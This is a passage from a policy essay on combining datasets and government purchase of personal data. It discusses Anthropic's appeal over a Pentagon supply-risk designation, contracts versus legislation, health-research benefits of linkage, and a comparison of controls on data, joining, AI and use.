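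Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government", Bloomberg Government reported in *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic argues in its petition that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not ruled on the petition by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably grant it.

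The case is about how the government may treat a supplier, so the court's decision will not settle whether the Pentagon may buy Americans' data and combine it.

### A contract or a law?

Contracts can be agreed faster than laws can be passed. OpenAI and the Pentagon settled their wording about purchased data within days, while a bill to restrict such purchases passed the House of Representatives in 2024 and then stalled. A supplier can also respond to a new technique as soon as its engineers notice it. OpenAI's contract refers to the surveillance laws as they stood at signing, so the company says a later, weaker law would not loosen its terms.

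But a contract binds only the parties to it. A customer who dislikes one supplier's terms can try another supplier, or run an open-weight model without a supplier monitoring its use. The people described in the data usually cannot enforce the terms and may never see them in full. The supplier can enforce them only by giving up a valuable customer, and the designation of Anthropic has shown other companies what may happen if they refuse.

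There is also a democratic objection. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington case. One of its fellows, Joel Thayer, argued that a company cannot embed itself in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Elected officials do answer to voters in a way that Anthropic does not. But this argument is about who should set the limits, and Congress is elected too, so anyone who thinks a company should not decide how the military uses purchased data has good reason to want Congress to decide by statute.

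A statute would cover every supplier and could give people a right to sue. It would still need inspectors with access to classified systems, because people cannot challenge searches they never hear about. An older law can also override a privacy rule, as the recent order on voter data showed. Legislation is still better than contract terms because it does not depend on one company's willingness to lose money, but the terms are worth having until a statute exists.

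### What linkage is good for

Every control on joining data also restricts useful joins. Pension agencies match their payments to death records to avoid paying people who have died. The US Census Bureau used existing government records to count some households that did not answer the 2020 census. Texas would have kept hundreds more citizens on its list of suspected non-citizens if the federal government had not added passport records to the search.

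Health research provides one of the clearest measured benefits of combining datasets. In 2020, researchers using OpenSAFELY linked the medical records of more than 17 million adults in England to 10,926 deaths related to COVID-19. After they adjusted for other factors, including existing illnesses and deprivation, Black and South Asian people were still almost one and a half times as likely to die as white people. This finding was also a mosaic effect, because neither the medical records nor the list of deaths could have shown it alone.

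The researchers did this inside a secure environment, so the public benefited without the release of a file that someone could match with a voter list. This approach works for planned research with a trusted host, but much less well for a journalist investigating the host. Someone also has to pay for the computers and the staff who check results.

### Four things to control

Proposals to prevent harmful combinations differ mainly in what they control.

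| What to control | Who favours it | What it can do | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The data | Bloomfield and colleagues, with their Biosecurity Data Levels for new pathogen data | Stop a join before anyone attempts it | Data that is already public, and what trained models have already learned |
| The act of joining | The US Congress in its 1988 matching law; Britain, with its re-identification offence | Make someone justify a match and answer for it | Matches on home computers, and datasets pooled in training |
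| The AI | Chen and colleagues; OpenAI, through the safeguards it runs | Slow down automated searches for many people | Ordinary software, open-weight models, and tasks split into innocent steps |
| The use | Anthropic; ACLU and CDT | Leave research and other useful joins alone | Criminals, secret uses, and harm that nobody can undo |

Adler's neighbour can make the match at home, without using AI or signing a contract. Making re-identification a crime might deter him, but only the clinic or the town could have made the match impossible, by controlling their data. Data controls are also the main option in biology, where a developer who pools datasets in training never performs a join that a regulator could inspect. These controls work best for measurements that nobody has published yet.

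Safeguards in AI models are almost irrelevant to the threat of an immigration agency matching names and taxpayer numbers, because the agency has legal access to much of the data and can match it with old software. Rules on joining and using data matter far more, provided that courts enforce them and Congress does not write exceptions so broad that the rules rarely apply.

An extortionist with a stolen archive will ignore any rules about how the data may be used. AI companies can slow the extortionist down by closing accounts, but only until the extortionist switches to an open-weight model. Better security helps more, as does deleting old records so that they can't be stolen and combined.

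When an agency buys data, limits on what it can buy and on how it can use the data can reinforce each other. The stalled House bill would bar law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying location records without a warrant. A ban on domestic surveillance, which OpenAI's contract attempts to impose on one customer, would also cover records an agency already has.

These measures also burden different people. Coarser birth dates make every epilepsy study that needs exact ages a little worse, even if no one ever looks for Adler. A rule about use hardly affects those researchers, but if someone breaks it, Adler is the one harmed.
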